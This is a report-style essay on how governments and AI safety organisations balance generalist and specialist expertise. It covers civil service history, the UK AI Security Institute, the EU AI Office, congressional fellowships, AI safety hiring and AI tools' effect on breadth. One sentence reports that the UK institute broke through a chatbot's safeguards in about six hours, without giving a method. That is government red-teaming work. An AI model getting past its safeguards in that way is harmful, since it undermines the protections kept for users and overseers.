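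In the fifth month, she shows the draft to a former export-licensing official, who knows which provisions the government enforces, and to a lawyer for a chip company, who has a strong reason to look for flaws. She also has to keep up with changes in the law. CNAS's *Export Controls* (2025) records that in August 2025 the US government decided to let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in exchange for a 15% payment. That decision would have immediately made a memo about the previous rules out of date, but she could still use what she had learned about memory.

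To test whether she knows enough, two engineers and an export-control lawyer prepare ten cases, each with a draft rule and the specifications of a chip she has not studied. For each case, she writes what the rule would prevent, how sure she is and what she would ask a specialist. The markers receive her answers mixed with those of a practising adviser, without knowing who wrote which. She passes if she makes no mistake that would have changed the advice and recognises the questions she can't answer.

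Ten cases are a much better test than three. Someone who makes a serious mistake in 30% of cases would make none in three cases about a third of the time (0.7³), but none in ten cases only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

If she passes, she has something close to interactional expertise in one narrow topic and can advise on where to set a limit. She would still have to ask a hardware security specialist whether smugglers could disable a tracking device inside a chip.

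### People who have crossed fields

Saif Khan's career resembles the invented lawyer's. He had a decade of experience as an intellectual property lawyer, according to his profile at CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where he studied chip supply chains. IFP adds that he later worked on chip policy at the National Security Council and was the commerce secretary's principal adviser on AI. However, he began with far more technical knowledge than the invented lawyer, because he had two degrees in physics and had worked for technology companies. CSET quotes him as saying that policymakers need a deep understanding of both export regulations and the technology, but the profiles do not explain how he learned what he did not already know.

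Brundage, who worked at the US Department of Energy and in universities before he joined OpenAI, is more open about how he learned. He writes that he failed repeatedly at many things he now does fairly reliably, and that he had recently had a paper rejected and abandoned several projects. But he eventually succeeded, and people who follow the same advice and fail seldom publish career guides, so readers cannot tell how often the advice works.

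One exception is *An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026), by a former software developer in Canada with a philosophy degree from Oxford. The developer wanted to help machine-learning researchers and policymakers understand each other, and prepared much as Ngo and Brundage recommend. The developer taught themselves statistics and calculus, took a practical course in deep learning, did a master's degree in international affairs and wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises. They also sent a senior official summaries of safety research every couple of weeks and completed a government internship.

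After graduating, the developer applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, as well as to organisations linked to the *International AI Safety Report*, and got no interviews. Officials and doctoral students had said that the developer sounded extremely well qualified. Such praise is weak evidence of someone's ability, because it is easy to give and nobody has to rely on the person's work afterwards.

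The developer blames a shortage of jobs in Canada, a lack of policy experience and the absence of a plan for convincing employers that the translation worked. The developer may have known enough, but had prepared to explain AI policy in general, and says they had no good answer when an application asked for the most impactful area of AI governance they had worked on. Specializing in one area might have given them an answer, but jobs would still have been scarce.

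Rejected applicants often cannot find out what they lacked. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven leaders and recruiters. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated of their careers, and seven wanted better feedback on applications. Without it, candidates could not tell whether they had a gap in their skills, had described their experience badly or had applied at the wrong time. One had been told to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what kind of project would count.

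## How do governments combine generalist officials with AI specialists?

Governments usually leave generalist officials in charge of policy and bring in AI specialists to advise them. Some gather the specialists in one institute, some borrow them for a year or two, and the US Congress once had a permanent office of specialists. These arrangements have brought technical people into government, but there is little evidence about which leads to better decisions. Specialists may want different laws from generalists, even when both agree on the facts.

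### Why civil services favour generalists

Suppose a government wants to regulate AI in hospitals. Doctors, patients, software companies and the finance ministry will want different things, and somebody has to weigh their demands. That person must also know how to get a bill through the legislature, which other departments have to agree, and what the minister can defend in public. An official who learned this while working on school funding can use it on AI, so many civil services move people between subjects every few years.

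In *New development* (2025), the public administration scholar Matthew Collins (not the sociologist Harry Collins) traces the British habit to the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854. At the time, many senior officials owed their jobs to family connections. Northcote and Trevelyan recommended promotion on merit and, for the first time, easy moves between departments.

Edward Bridges, then head of the civil service, gave a classic defence of the "all-rounder" in a 1950 lecture, *Portrait of a Profession*. He argued that someone who has done five different jobs in 15 years learns to spot the points that will decide a dispute, even when they know little about the subject.

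Some of the system's supporters thought too much expertise was harmful. A member of a team that studied the service in the 1960s recalled in the New Statesman that officials changed jobs every two years because knowing too much was thought to cloud their judgment. Specialists were "on tap, but not on top", meaning that they advised but were not in charge.

### The Fulton Report

In 1966, Harold Wilson's government asked a committee under Lord Fulton to review the British civil service. Its report, *The Civil Service* (1968), called the "cult of the generalist" obsolete. Senior officials rarely stayed in a job for more than two or three years, so they often had to advise on subjects they did not understand well enough. The committee thought this led to bad policy and made it harder for officials to work with outside experts.

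It also objected to how the service treated specialists. Engineers and scientists often worked in a separate hierarchy, while a parallel group of generalists made decisions about policy and money. This slowed decisions and often left nobody clearly in charge. The service employed only 309 accountants and did not let them take responsibility for financial control.

The committee wanted administrators to specialise early in their careers, in either economic and financial work or social policy, and it wanted specialists to learn management, not simply replace the generalists. Its ideal official was much like what recruiters now call T-shaped.

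Some committee members defended the generalists. Lord Simey dissented from the opening chapter, which he thought unfair to the service. The members also disagreed about whether to favour applicants with relevant degrees. Opponents argued that the service should recruit the ablest people, whatever they had studied, and train them afterwards. Wilson's government agreed with the opponents. Even the majority accepted that frequent moves made officials good at running the government machine and serving ministers.

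Rodney Lowe, the civil service's official historian, is scathing about the report's quality, according to *The Official History of the British Civil Service*, a Times Higher Education review of his book. One weakness is that the committee never tested whether specialists made better policy. Its consultants studied how officials worked. This could show that officials changed jobs too often, but not how much this harmed their decisions.

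The government did replace the many separate classes of official with a single system of grades. Matthew Collins points out that this made it easier for people to move between very different kinds of work, almost the opposite of what the committee wanted from administrators. Later reviews repeated the committee's complaints, and in February 2025 the head of the civil service's policy profession again announced the "end of the generalist". Collins doubts that much will change while officials win promotion for varied experience. Someone who spends eight years learning about AI chips may advise ministers better but be promoted more slowly than colleagues who have had four jobs in that time.

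### Specialists in one body

Britain has since built an institution in which AI specialists have much more authority. The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's science and technology department, tests advanced AI models and tells ministers and security agencies what it finds. According to *Director AISI*, its June 2026 advertisement for a new director, the director and the chief research officer lead the institute as equals. The chief research officer is responsible for the science, and the director for policy, national security and operations. They lead about 200 people, more than 100 of them technical staff.

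Having two equal leaders addresses the Fulton Committee's complaint that specialists could not reach the top, though it could leave unclear who decides. The institute also kept some of the old generalist ideal. It wanted a director with a strong understanding of AI or a proven ability to acquire technical expertise quickly, a requirement that Bridges's all-rounder could meet. But it expects the director to stay for at least three years, partly to build depth.

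The institute needed exceptions to normal civil service rules to hire its researchers. AI companies often have people start work within a week of applying, as the Civil Service Commission explains in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), so the Commission let the institute fill some specialist posts without open competition if it held technical and behavioural interviews. The institute also needed an exception on pay. Tech Nation's advertisement for a *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* listed a top package of £145,000, made up of a £68,770 salary and a £76,230 allowance for technical talent.

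The institute has had impressive results testing AI models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, says that the institute's staff found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. They broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

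It is harder to tell whether ministers make better decisions because of this work. The institute cannot order a company to fix anything, and companies do not tell it how they train their top models. Other parts of the state can also struggle to reach its specialists. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee complained that it had waited almost two months for a reply after requesting a meeting for its inquiry into AI and work. Training may help generalists depend less on such meetings. One course developed at the institute has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

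The EU AI Office has legal powers that the British institute lacks, but it has found specialists harder to recruit. It enforces the EU's AI Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that make general-purpose models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the staff of its two enforcement units at 71.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 more posts in 2027, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. Technology specialists and lawyers will work in the same case teams to investigate possible breaches. The operations specialists will have a generalist role, keeping track of dealings with each company and noticing when it misses a deadline. Contracts last one year at first and six years at most, so the office may lose people just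 as they become good at the work.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, attributes the office's difficulty hiring to low pay, a hiring process that takes months, and a rule that staff must be EU citizens. At least two people had left the office that year for the British institute. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the two enforcement units needed at least 200 people, but the new posts will bring them to about 111 if nobody leaves.

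| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Tests models and advises government | Enforces the AI Act |
| Power over AI companies | None | Can demand information, order changes and impose fines |
| Staff in 2026 | About 200, over half of them technical | 71 in the two enforcement units |
| Pay for specialists | Up to £145,000 | About $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, with little tax |
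| Who can apply | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical posts | EU citizens |

The Commission can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists. They add specialist knowledge at low cost, but outside advisers cannot run an investigation day to day.

### Specialists on loan to legislators

A member of Congress has a small staff that must cover every subject that comes up for a vote. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says staff increasingly come to him because their boss wants to "do something on AI" but has given them no other direction. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, he describes a shortage of technical talent, especially on the right.

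Fellowships supply some of the technical expertise that governments lack. TechCongress, a nonprofit, pays technologists to work in a congressional office for a year, and an older scheme already placed health professionals in the same way. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that TechCongress has placed 140 people. One of them, Victoria Houed, hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. Like many technically strong newcomers, she had not realised how much depends on a person's committee, rank and length of service, which she says matter more than good ideas.

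A gap in knowledge of how government works may take longer to fill than a gap in technical knowledge. Kumar Garg, who helps donors fund science and technology, said in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that a determined person can reach the edge of a technical topic fairly soon by talking to everyone who works on it, but that learning how to get a provision into the annual defence bill takes time. If Garg is right, a one-year fellowship may end about when the fellow becomes most useful.

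However, TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the 130 people placed by December 2025, about 27%, had become full-time congressional staff. Roll Call reports that two-thirds of former fellows move into public service or nonprofits. These figures measure careers rather than the quality of laws, and people who apply may have been planning to leave industry anyway. Fellows and their supervisors have also said in interviews that fellows are particularly valuable in meetings with outside groups, where they can question a company's technical claims. But the programme remains small, with 15 fellows placed in January 2026, or about one for every 36 members of Congress.

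The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a similar one- or two-year programme that also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. Its funding has caused a dispute. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that the institute's first funder, Open Philanthropy, was also an early backer of OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he describes the arrangement as the AI industry putting its own people into Congress.

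Other critics have nearly the opposite worry. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, drew on reporting by Politico and accused the fellows of pushing policymakers to focus on AI as a threat to human existence. A company that wants light regulation would be unlikely to fund that. But both criticisms rest on the fact that a private donor with views on AI paid for people who help write AI policy.

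Public records only partly show who funds the Horizon Institute. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* list $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, a foundation that worked closely with Open Philanthropy. Most of the rest came through organisations such as the National Philanthropic Trust, which pass on money from donors the filings do not have to name. TechCongress takes no more than 20% of its budget from any one funder and says its funders have no influence over which fellows it chooses or where they work.

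A funder's interest is a reason to check a fellow's advice, but it does not show that the advice is biased. Offices without a fellow may also get worse advice, because they rely more on briefings from AI companies. Google and Meta spent a combined $42.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer, although only part of that lobbying concerned AI. Congress could avoid most of the dispute by paying for more technical staff itself.

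### A permanent office of advisers

Congress used to combine generalist lawmakers with technical specialists through the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office eventually had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. For each study, staff specialists worked with a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject. The staff usually set out several options and left Congress to choose.

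In 1984 the office published a study of President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space, written by the physicist Ashton Carter. He concluded that the chance of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to serve as a basis for national policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the study. The office had independent experts review it instead, and they supported Carter. A fellow on a one-year contract would have found such pressure much harder to withstand.

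The new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995, as part of a wider effort to cut spending on Congress. Critics also complained that its reports, which often took more than a year, came too late for the votes they were meant to inform. Speed matters even more for AI. A two-year study of what chatbots can do would be out of date by the time it was published, though one that slow could still be useful on a question such as who should pay when an AI system injures a patient.

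Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. That same year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team that writes similar assessments. A review by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended building on existing agencies like the Accountability Office rather than reopening the old office. The Accountability Office's team still operates, but Congress still relies on fellows and company briefings as well.

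### Do generalists and specialists want different laws?

Advisers have preferences as well as knowledge, and those preferences may depend on how broad their work is. A government can pass one AI law for the whole economy, as the EU did, or let banking, health and other regulators each write their own rules.

For *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors*, published in *Public Policy and Administration*, Trein, Lemke and Varone (2026) surveyed more than 190 organisations and individuals in France, Germany and Switzerland who deal with AI in banking, health or social welfare, or with AI policy itself. They defined generalists as those active in several policy sectors, such as trade unions and public interest groups, and specialists as those who worked mostly in one, such as professional associations and government agencies. They expected generalists to favour one broad AI law and specialists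 to favour separate rules for each sector.

They tested this with Bayesian regression models, which use the data to estimate how probable each possible strength of a relationship is. The results leaned the way they expected, but they call the evidence only "indicative". If such a model gave, for example, an 85% probability that generalists are keener on a broad law, there would still be about a one in seven chance that they are not. The sample is also small. If the respondents were spread evenly over three countries and four policy areas, there would be only about 16 in each group.

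The difference was clearest when people considered whether a general AI law should cover their own field. Support was markedly lower in fields with many specialists, such as health.

This is weak evidence about breadth of knowledge, because the study classified respondents by where they were active, not by what they knew. A trade union counts as a generalist even if its AI adviser has spent 20 years on employment law. Self-interest could also explain much of the pattern, since a health agency might lose power to a central AI regulator. Jann and Wegrich make a similar argument in *Generalists and specialists in executive politics*. They think officials' views come more from their position in an organisation than from their training. On this account, an official who moved from the health ministry to a central AI unit might change their views without learning anything new. Jann and Wegrich also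 think specialists are usually well placed to defeat reforms that cut across departments.

People may also favor an approach that they doubt will work. *Policy Integration for Realists* (Trein and Varone, 2026), which draws on the same survey, found that many respondents considered an integrated approach important, but most thought governments could not enforce a fully integrated set of rules. A generalist who prefers integrated rules and a specialist who prefers sector rules might therefore both recommend sector rules.

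When a minister asks a health regulator whether hospitals need their own AI rules, the answer will mix knowledge with preference. It would help to ask first how each option would affect a particular product, such as software that reads scans, and then which option the regulator prefers. If the regulator and a central AI unit agree on the effects but prefer different options, more technical evidence probably won't settle the matter. The old fear that knowing too much clouds an official's judgment is therefore partly justified. But the generalists in the survey were partial too, leaning towards the broad law.

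### AI experts or sector experts?

Most of these arrangements were designed to bring in people who understand AI. Some people think governments now have a greater need for experts in the fields that use it. Carol Kuntz makes part of this case in *Help Wanted*, an essay for CSIS, a Washington think tank on security policy. She gives the example of an algorithm that is very good at recognising enemy tanks because its developers trained it on pictures of Russian ones. An AI expert could confirm its accuracy, but a soldier would know that an ally in this operation also uses Russian tanks and that the algorithm might target them.

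Kuntz wants soldiers to learn the assumptions behind such algorithms and to practise spotting when an operation violates those assumptions. She also wants developers to build decision aids that force AI experts and soldiers to reconcile their views before an algorithm is used. Governments already employ many doctors, soldiers and bank supervisors, but they may lack people in those professions who know enough about AI to see where it will fail. Kuntz does not make the stronger claim that sector experts are scarcer than AI experts, which is harder to support given how many governments already employ.

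The case for technical staff is strongest when governments regulate the companies that build AI. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that setting a limit on computing power, or deciding what an auditor must be able to check, takes people who know in detail how companies train and release models. Such people are scarce outside the companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as thinner than the EU's own small team.

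Which shortage is worse therefore depends on what a government is trying to regulate, and nobody seems to have measured both. The EU AI Office is recruiting for both needs, and its list of technology specialists includes people who combine knowledge of AI with expertise in a particular danger, such as biological weapons. Hiring more sector experts could also change the laws themselves. If the pattern that Trein and colleagues found is real, a health specialist who joins an AI policy team will be more likely than the rest of the team to argue that the general law should exempt hospitals.

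## Is the AI safety field short of generalists?

AI safety organisations have trouble filling generalist roles, especially senior ones, partly because of how they hire. There is much less evidence that the field lacks people with broad knowledge. The best evidence comes from policy work, where employers say that technically skilled candidates often do not understand how government works.

### The case for a shortage

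In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that generalist roles had become harder to fill than research posts. They counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and about seven programmes for other kinds of work, which they expected to train around 300. They also reported that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A generalist vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, they said, but often no more than five are competent, committed to the cause and familiar enough with AI safety.

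The 300 include journalists, communications specialists, founders of organisations, and people who want to work on AI policy in the United States or the EU. Only one of the seven programmes, for students who run university AI safety groups, prepares people for fieldbuilding, but most of its participants intend to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimate that this programme and a few places on another fellowship lead to only five to ten fieldbuilding hires a year.

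These counts are weak evidence of a shortage because they leave out the number of jobs. The same organisations estimate that a few thousand people work in AI safety research and a few hundred in generalist roles, a ratio of about ten to one. The training programmes produce seven or eight researchers for every non-researcher, which is roughly in line with that ratio. People can also learn programme management in almost any industry, while few places outside the field teach AI safety research.

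The hiring figures matter more, but they come from the two organisations' own experience and from anecdotes about unnamed employers. For generalist roles, the organisations looked mainly at employers that wanted more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory course provides. Few people outside the field could meet that requirement, even if they were good at the job.

Kairos and Constellation's essay also invited people to apply to the Generator Residency, a training programme they were launching to fill the gap. The programme gave them a reason to stress the shortage, though they may equally have launched it because they had seen the shortage themselves. They claim only that suitable people are harder to find for generalist roles than for research, not that generalist roles matter more.

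Other employers describe similar problems. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that chiefs of staff were among the hardest people to find, along with people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, says it needs more people to decide which projects to fund. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new member of its AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Grantmaking probably does call for a generalist, since the same person may have to compare a proposal for laboratory experiments with one for a policy campaign.

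But these accounts are not fully independent. Coefficient Giving was recruiting when it described its shortage, and it has since given Kairos $50 million for two years of work. Kairos (2026) says that the funder substantially shaped the strategy behind its new plans. Their agreement about what the field needs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be.

### The Generator Residency

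Twenty-seven people took part in the first residency, which ran for three months in Berkeley in the summer of 2026. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their projects. One resident served as chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation, mainly helping him recruit. Another interviewed more than ten managers in the field, who typically get no training when they take on the job, and designed workshops for them. Two residents organised an eight-day course in Washington for 15 technical people considering policy work. A few projects were closer to research, such as a tool for interviewing AI models about their welfare.

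Many of the residents were working on recruitment and training for AI safety. Some of the demand for generalists therefore comes from efforts to grow the field, and that demand rises with spending on recruitment whether or not the research is going better. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and 12 by the time it announced its new funding, and it wanted 18 by the end of the year.

Kairos calls the first cohort successful but gives no figures for how many residents found jobs. The organisers hoped that, within 12 months of the programme's end, they would place most of those who wanted work, so they have until August 2027. Even a high placement rate would be hard to interpret, because the organisers chose promising people, some of whom would have found jobs anyway.

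The most informative result so far comes from a resident who tried to match experienced operations staff with vacancies. In July 2026 the resident reviewed 27 searches for senior operations staff and found that employers had filled only seven in the previous six months. Many of the searches had lasted at least four months, and some had drawn many hundreds of applicants.

The resident first assumed that hardly any suitable people existed, but changed their mind after talking to about 100 people, roughly 40% of whom had more than ten years' experience. Many of the experienced people knew a fair amount about AI safety and cared about it. Employers had often rejected them at the first stage without explanation, or at the last stage because they did not fit the organisation's culture. The 100 people were not a random sample, since many came from the residency or a conference, and an employer might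 have judged them less favourably. The resident's roughly 60 referrals had led to few offers, but the oldest referral was only two weeks old.

The April figures may also be going out of date. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has added a track for founders and fieldbuilders, and Kairos reports that many more people have begun moving from research into generalist roles. These people still have to prove themselves to employers. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*, a guide by people involved in the residency, says that the field loses most candidates after they learn about AI safety but before they have a record that would get them into a fellowship.

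### Keen juniors and experienced outsiders

*New talent is coming to AI safety* is the second part of an interview study that two career-changers began independently of Kairos and Constellation. For the first part, they contacted about 20 organisations and based their findings on seven interviews, including one follow-up, and one written reply. Most of the organisations that responded worked on fieldbuilding and governance. Both career-changers had struggled to enter the field, and they acknowledge that this made them likely to see a gap.

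Nearly everyone consulted said or implied that employers usually fill generalist roles through personal connections. An employer might approach someone it knows or ask a departing employee to suggest a successor. Open hiring rounds often drew too few applicants, or applicants who did not know the field.

One leader of a small, established research organisation said that finding generalists was not among its main problems. It had filled its latest operations vacancy through a referral. This is consistent with the other accounts, because an employer with good contacts may never notice a shortage that troubles a newer organisation. But it makes "the field is short of generalists" too broad a claim.

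The interviewees also disagreed with Kairos and Constellation about which people are scarce. They saw plenty of keen juniors but few people with years of experience running organisations or dealing with governments and businesses. Kairos and Constellation would like to hire senior people too, but their three-month residency mainly prepares newcomers and cannot replace 15 years of managing people.

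In the second part of the study, the hiring problem looks more like one of selection. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready to go further, far more than the five or fewer that Kairos and Constellation describe. However, another organisation found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone whose background looked less suitable did very well. An employer who judged by CVs alone could easily be wrong about whether there is a shortage.

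Some employers would also rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that tested how well candidates knew the community, such as which events they had attended. In a small organisation, a bad hire and a post left empty for most of a year can both do a lot of damage.

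Pay may also play a part. Kairos advertises salaries of $105,000 to $145,000 for its junior generalist roles, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technical posts usually pay more, which is one reason many student organisers who could go into fieldbuilding choose research. The case for a shortage would be stronger if employers raised salaries and still could not fill the posts.

### How much AI safety must an outsider know?

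Several people in the first round of interviews thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. One organisation hired someone with no experience in the field to manage its relations with other institutions, and reported that this person learned quickly and made the organisation much more effective. Some leaders in Barnes's survey likewise thought that, outside technical research, an introductory course or fellowship could be enough for a talented person or someone with one to three years of relevant experience.

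A critic who had run a small AI safety organisation doubted this. He thought newcomers would need a lot of individual mentoring, which few organisations provide, and suspected that people who said otherwise had low standards. He also warned that people can easily reduce the field's competing views to a few bullet points and believe they have understood them.

The two sides may have different jobs in mind. The critic accepted that an accountant might manage without knowing much about AI safety, but worried about people who would later be promoted into jobs that involve strategy. Someone who chooses which researchers to fund has to know whose work specialists respect and why, and Harry Collins's experience among physicists suggests that learning this takes far longer than a few weeks.

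Research management falls between these cases, and the interviewees disagreed about it. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without knowing the research. Another thought the manager could learn the background in weeks and that seniority mattered more. Nobody has compared how managers with and without a research background perform.

Kairos and Constellation say that programme managers need a detailed picture of the field, but also that motivated juniors can acquire the necessary skills fairly quickly. If so, an experienced outsider probably could too, unless the juniors have already learned much of what they need in university groups.

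### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Breadth within research is a separate matter. In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and other experts about what technical AI safety teams needed. It divided researchers into three types but noted that few people fit only one.

Connectors use a general theory of how AI systems might become dangerous to decide which experiments are worth doing, and they often start new lines of research. MATS's examples include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Iterators run experiments in quick succession and learn from each one. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of MATS's examples. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at communicating and at managing people and projects.

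None of these types is the same as a generalist. A Connector joins two bodies of knowledge, but both may lie within AI alignment, and they may know nothing about law or economics. Amplifiers are closest to people in generalist roles and may have varied backgrounds, but MATS defined the type by its skills and did not measure how many fields anyone knew.

The table shows what each kind of employer or funder wanted most in 2024.

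| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at companies building the most advanced AI | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had long lists of experiments and needed people to run them. Most small organisations already had a Connector as their founder, so a second would have been much less useful than people to carry out the founder's ideas. Funders wanted more work on a few promising approaches and fewer speculative new ones. University researchers also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than the companies did because they wanted to relate today's models to older ideas about AI.

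Many interviewees wanted roughly 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. These numbers understate how much the managers matter, because even a small shortage of them can delay a lot of research. If each Amplifier can manage five Iterators, an organisation that finds only eight Amplifiers has nobody to manage ten of its 50 Iterators.

The low demand for Connectors is harder to interpret. A reader of the report objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A new Connector may be most useful in an organisation that does not exist yet, and MATS deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

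The 2024 interviews did not show a shortage of people with big ideas. MATS suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors, who had few jobs to go to. One interviewee complained that many "idea guys" did not have very good ideas.

### Why Connectors may gain

MATS Research repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations still wanted Iterators most, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. They thought AI would do more of the daily work of running experiments, leaving people to decide which questions were worth asking.

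This is employers' forecast of their own needs, and MATS Research had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up. Interviewees in 2024 had disagreed about what the field would need later. The forecast also assumes that AI will improve at running experiments sooner than at choosing them. Studies of AI assistance can test that assumption more directly than a survey of employers can.

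Both rounds also found a shortage of people who could supervise others. In 2025 many organisations had more promising juniors than their senior researchers could mentor, even when they had money to hire them. So they looked for people who could work alone from the start, and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. New graduates would have the same trouble getting hired whether they were Connectors or Iterators. These employers were short of experienced people, whether that experience was in one field or several.

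### Technical people who do not know government

The 2025 interviews come closest to showing a shortage of broad knowledge in their discussion of governance. Employers told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. Successful candidates also had to build relationships with people who disagreed with them and accept partial victories.

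AI governance work requires knowledge of two fields. An engineer who wants a rule on AI testing has to know what a test can detect, which agency could require it and whether that agency has the legal power to do so. However, only a minority of the 23 interviews concerned governance, so the sample was small. MATS had left governance organisations out of its 2024 analysis because it had too little information about them.

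Barnes's finding that people with policy experience are hard to hire also suggests a shortage of generalists, but employers may want the experience more than breadth of knowledge. The former software developer in Canada had studied both machine learning and international affairs, yet got no interviews.

Much of the knowledge these employers want is tacit, such as a sense of when a proposal has a chance of passing. People in the MATS Research interviews therefore recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks, and thought this far more useful than having them write policy papers alone. The leaders Barnes surveyed thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty, so a machine-learning researcher might learn enough from a year or two in a legislator's office, without another degree.

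## Do AI tools make breadth or depth more valuable?

Several experiments have found that AI tools help people produce work outside their own field. There is much less evidence that the tools help people judge such work, and judging it still seems to take some knowledge of the field. It is too early to tell whether generalists or specialists gain more overall.

### Two arguments about cheap expertise

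Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, argues in *Why Generalists Own the Future* that AI favours generalists. He reasons that a language model supplies specialist knowledge on demand, so people who like to move between fields can learn a new one much faster, and knowing which questions to ask becomes the scarce skill. He also thinks generalists do best on problems with unclear rules and slow or misleading feedback, where he considered language models weak. He wrote this when GPT-4o was a leading model, and AI has since solved important open problems in mathematics. But mathematicians can find out for certain whether a proof works, so Shipper may still be right about problems that don't allow such a check, such as drafting a treaty.

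Shipper was replying to his friend Nat Eliason, who had called trying to be a generalist "the worst professional mistake you can make right now". Eliason argued that because AI gives everyone basic competence in every office skill, only depth stays scarce, and few employers will pay for someone whose main asset is basic competence in many skills. A related argument is that somebody has to check what AI produces, which also takes depth. The economist David Autor, quoted by Charter, a publication about work, says that AI can extend people's expertise if they have a sound foundation, but is a "structural hazard" if they don't.

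Some made-up numbers show how the need to check AI's answers affects who gains from them. Suppose a specialist scores 90 out of 100 in law and 10 in chip engineering, a generalist scores 50 in each, and AI scores 60 in each. If anyone can use the AI's answers as they are, the specialist rises to 90 and 60, and the generalist only to 60 and 60. This is Eliason's case. Now suppose people need a score of at least 30 in a field to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and gain nothing otherwise. The specialist stays at 90 and 10, while the generalist still reaches 60 in both. If they need a score of 70, AI helps neither of them. The need to check answers therefore favours generalists only if moderate knowledge is enough to do it.

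### The Procter & Gamble experiment

The best-known test took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results of 791 employees, in research and development or commercial jobs, who attended one-day online workshops in mid-2024. They tried to solve real problems from their own part of the business, such as finding an idea for a new product or package.

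The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one technical and one commercial member. Expert judges then scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

| | Average quality, compared with people alone without AI | Proposals rated in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, without AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
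| Alone, with AI | +0.37 standard deviations | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 standard deviations | 15.0% |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average proposal to about the 64th percentile of proposals by people working alone without AI. One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Employees who seldom worked on new products also did about as well alone with AI as pairs without AI that included someone who regularly did such work.

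Technical staff working without AI proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more commercial ones, but when both groups used AI, their ideas were about equally technical. The judges did not rate balanced ideas any lower. This supports Shipper's view, because the tool supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have contributed.

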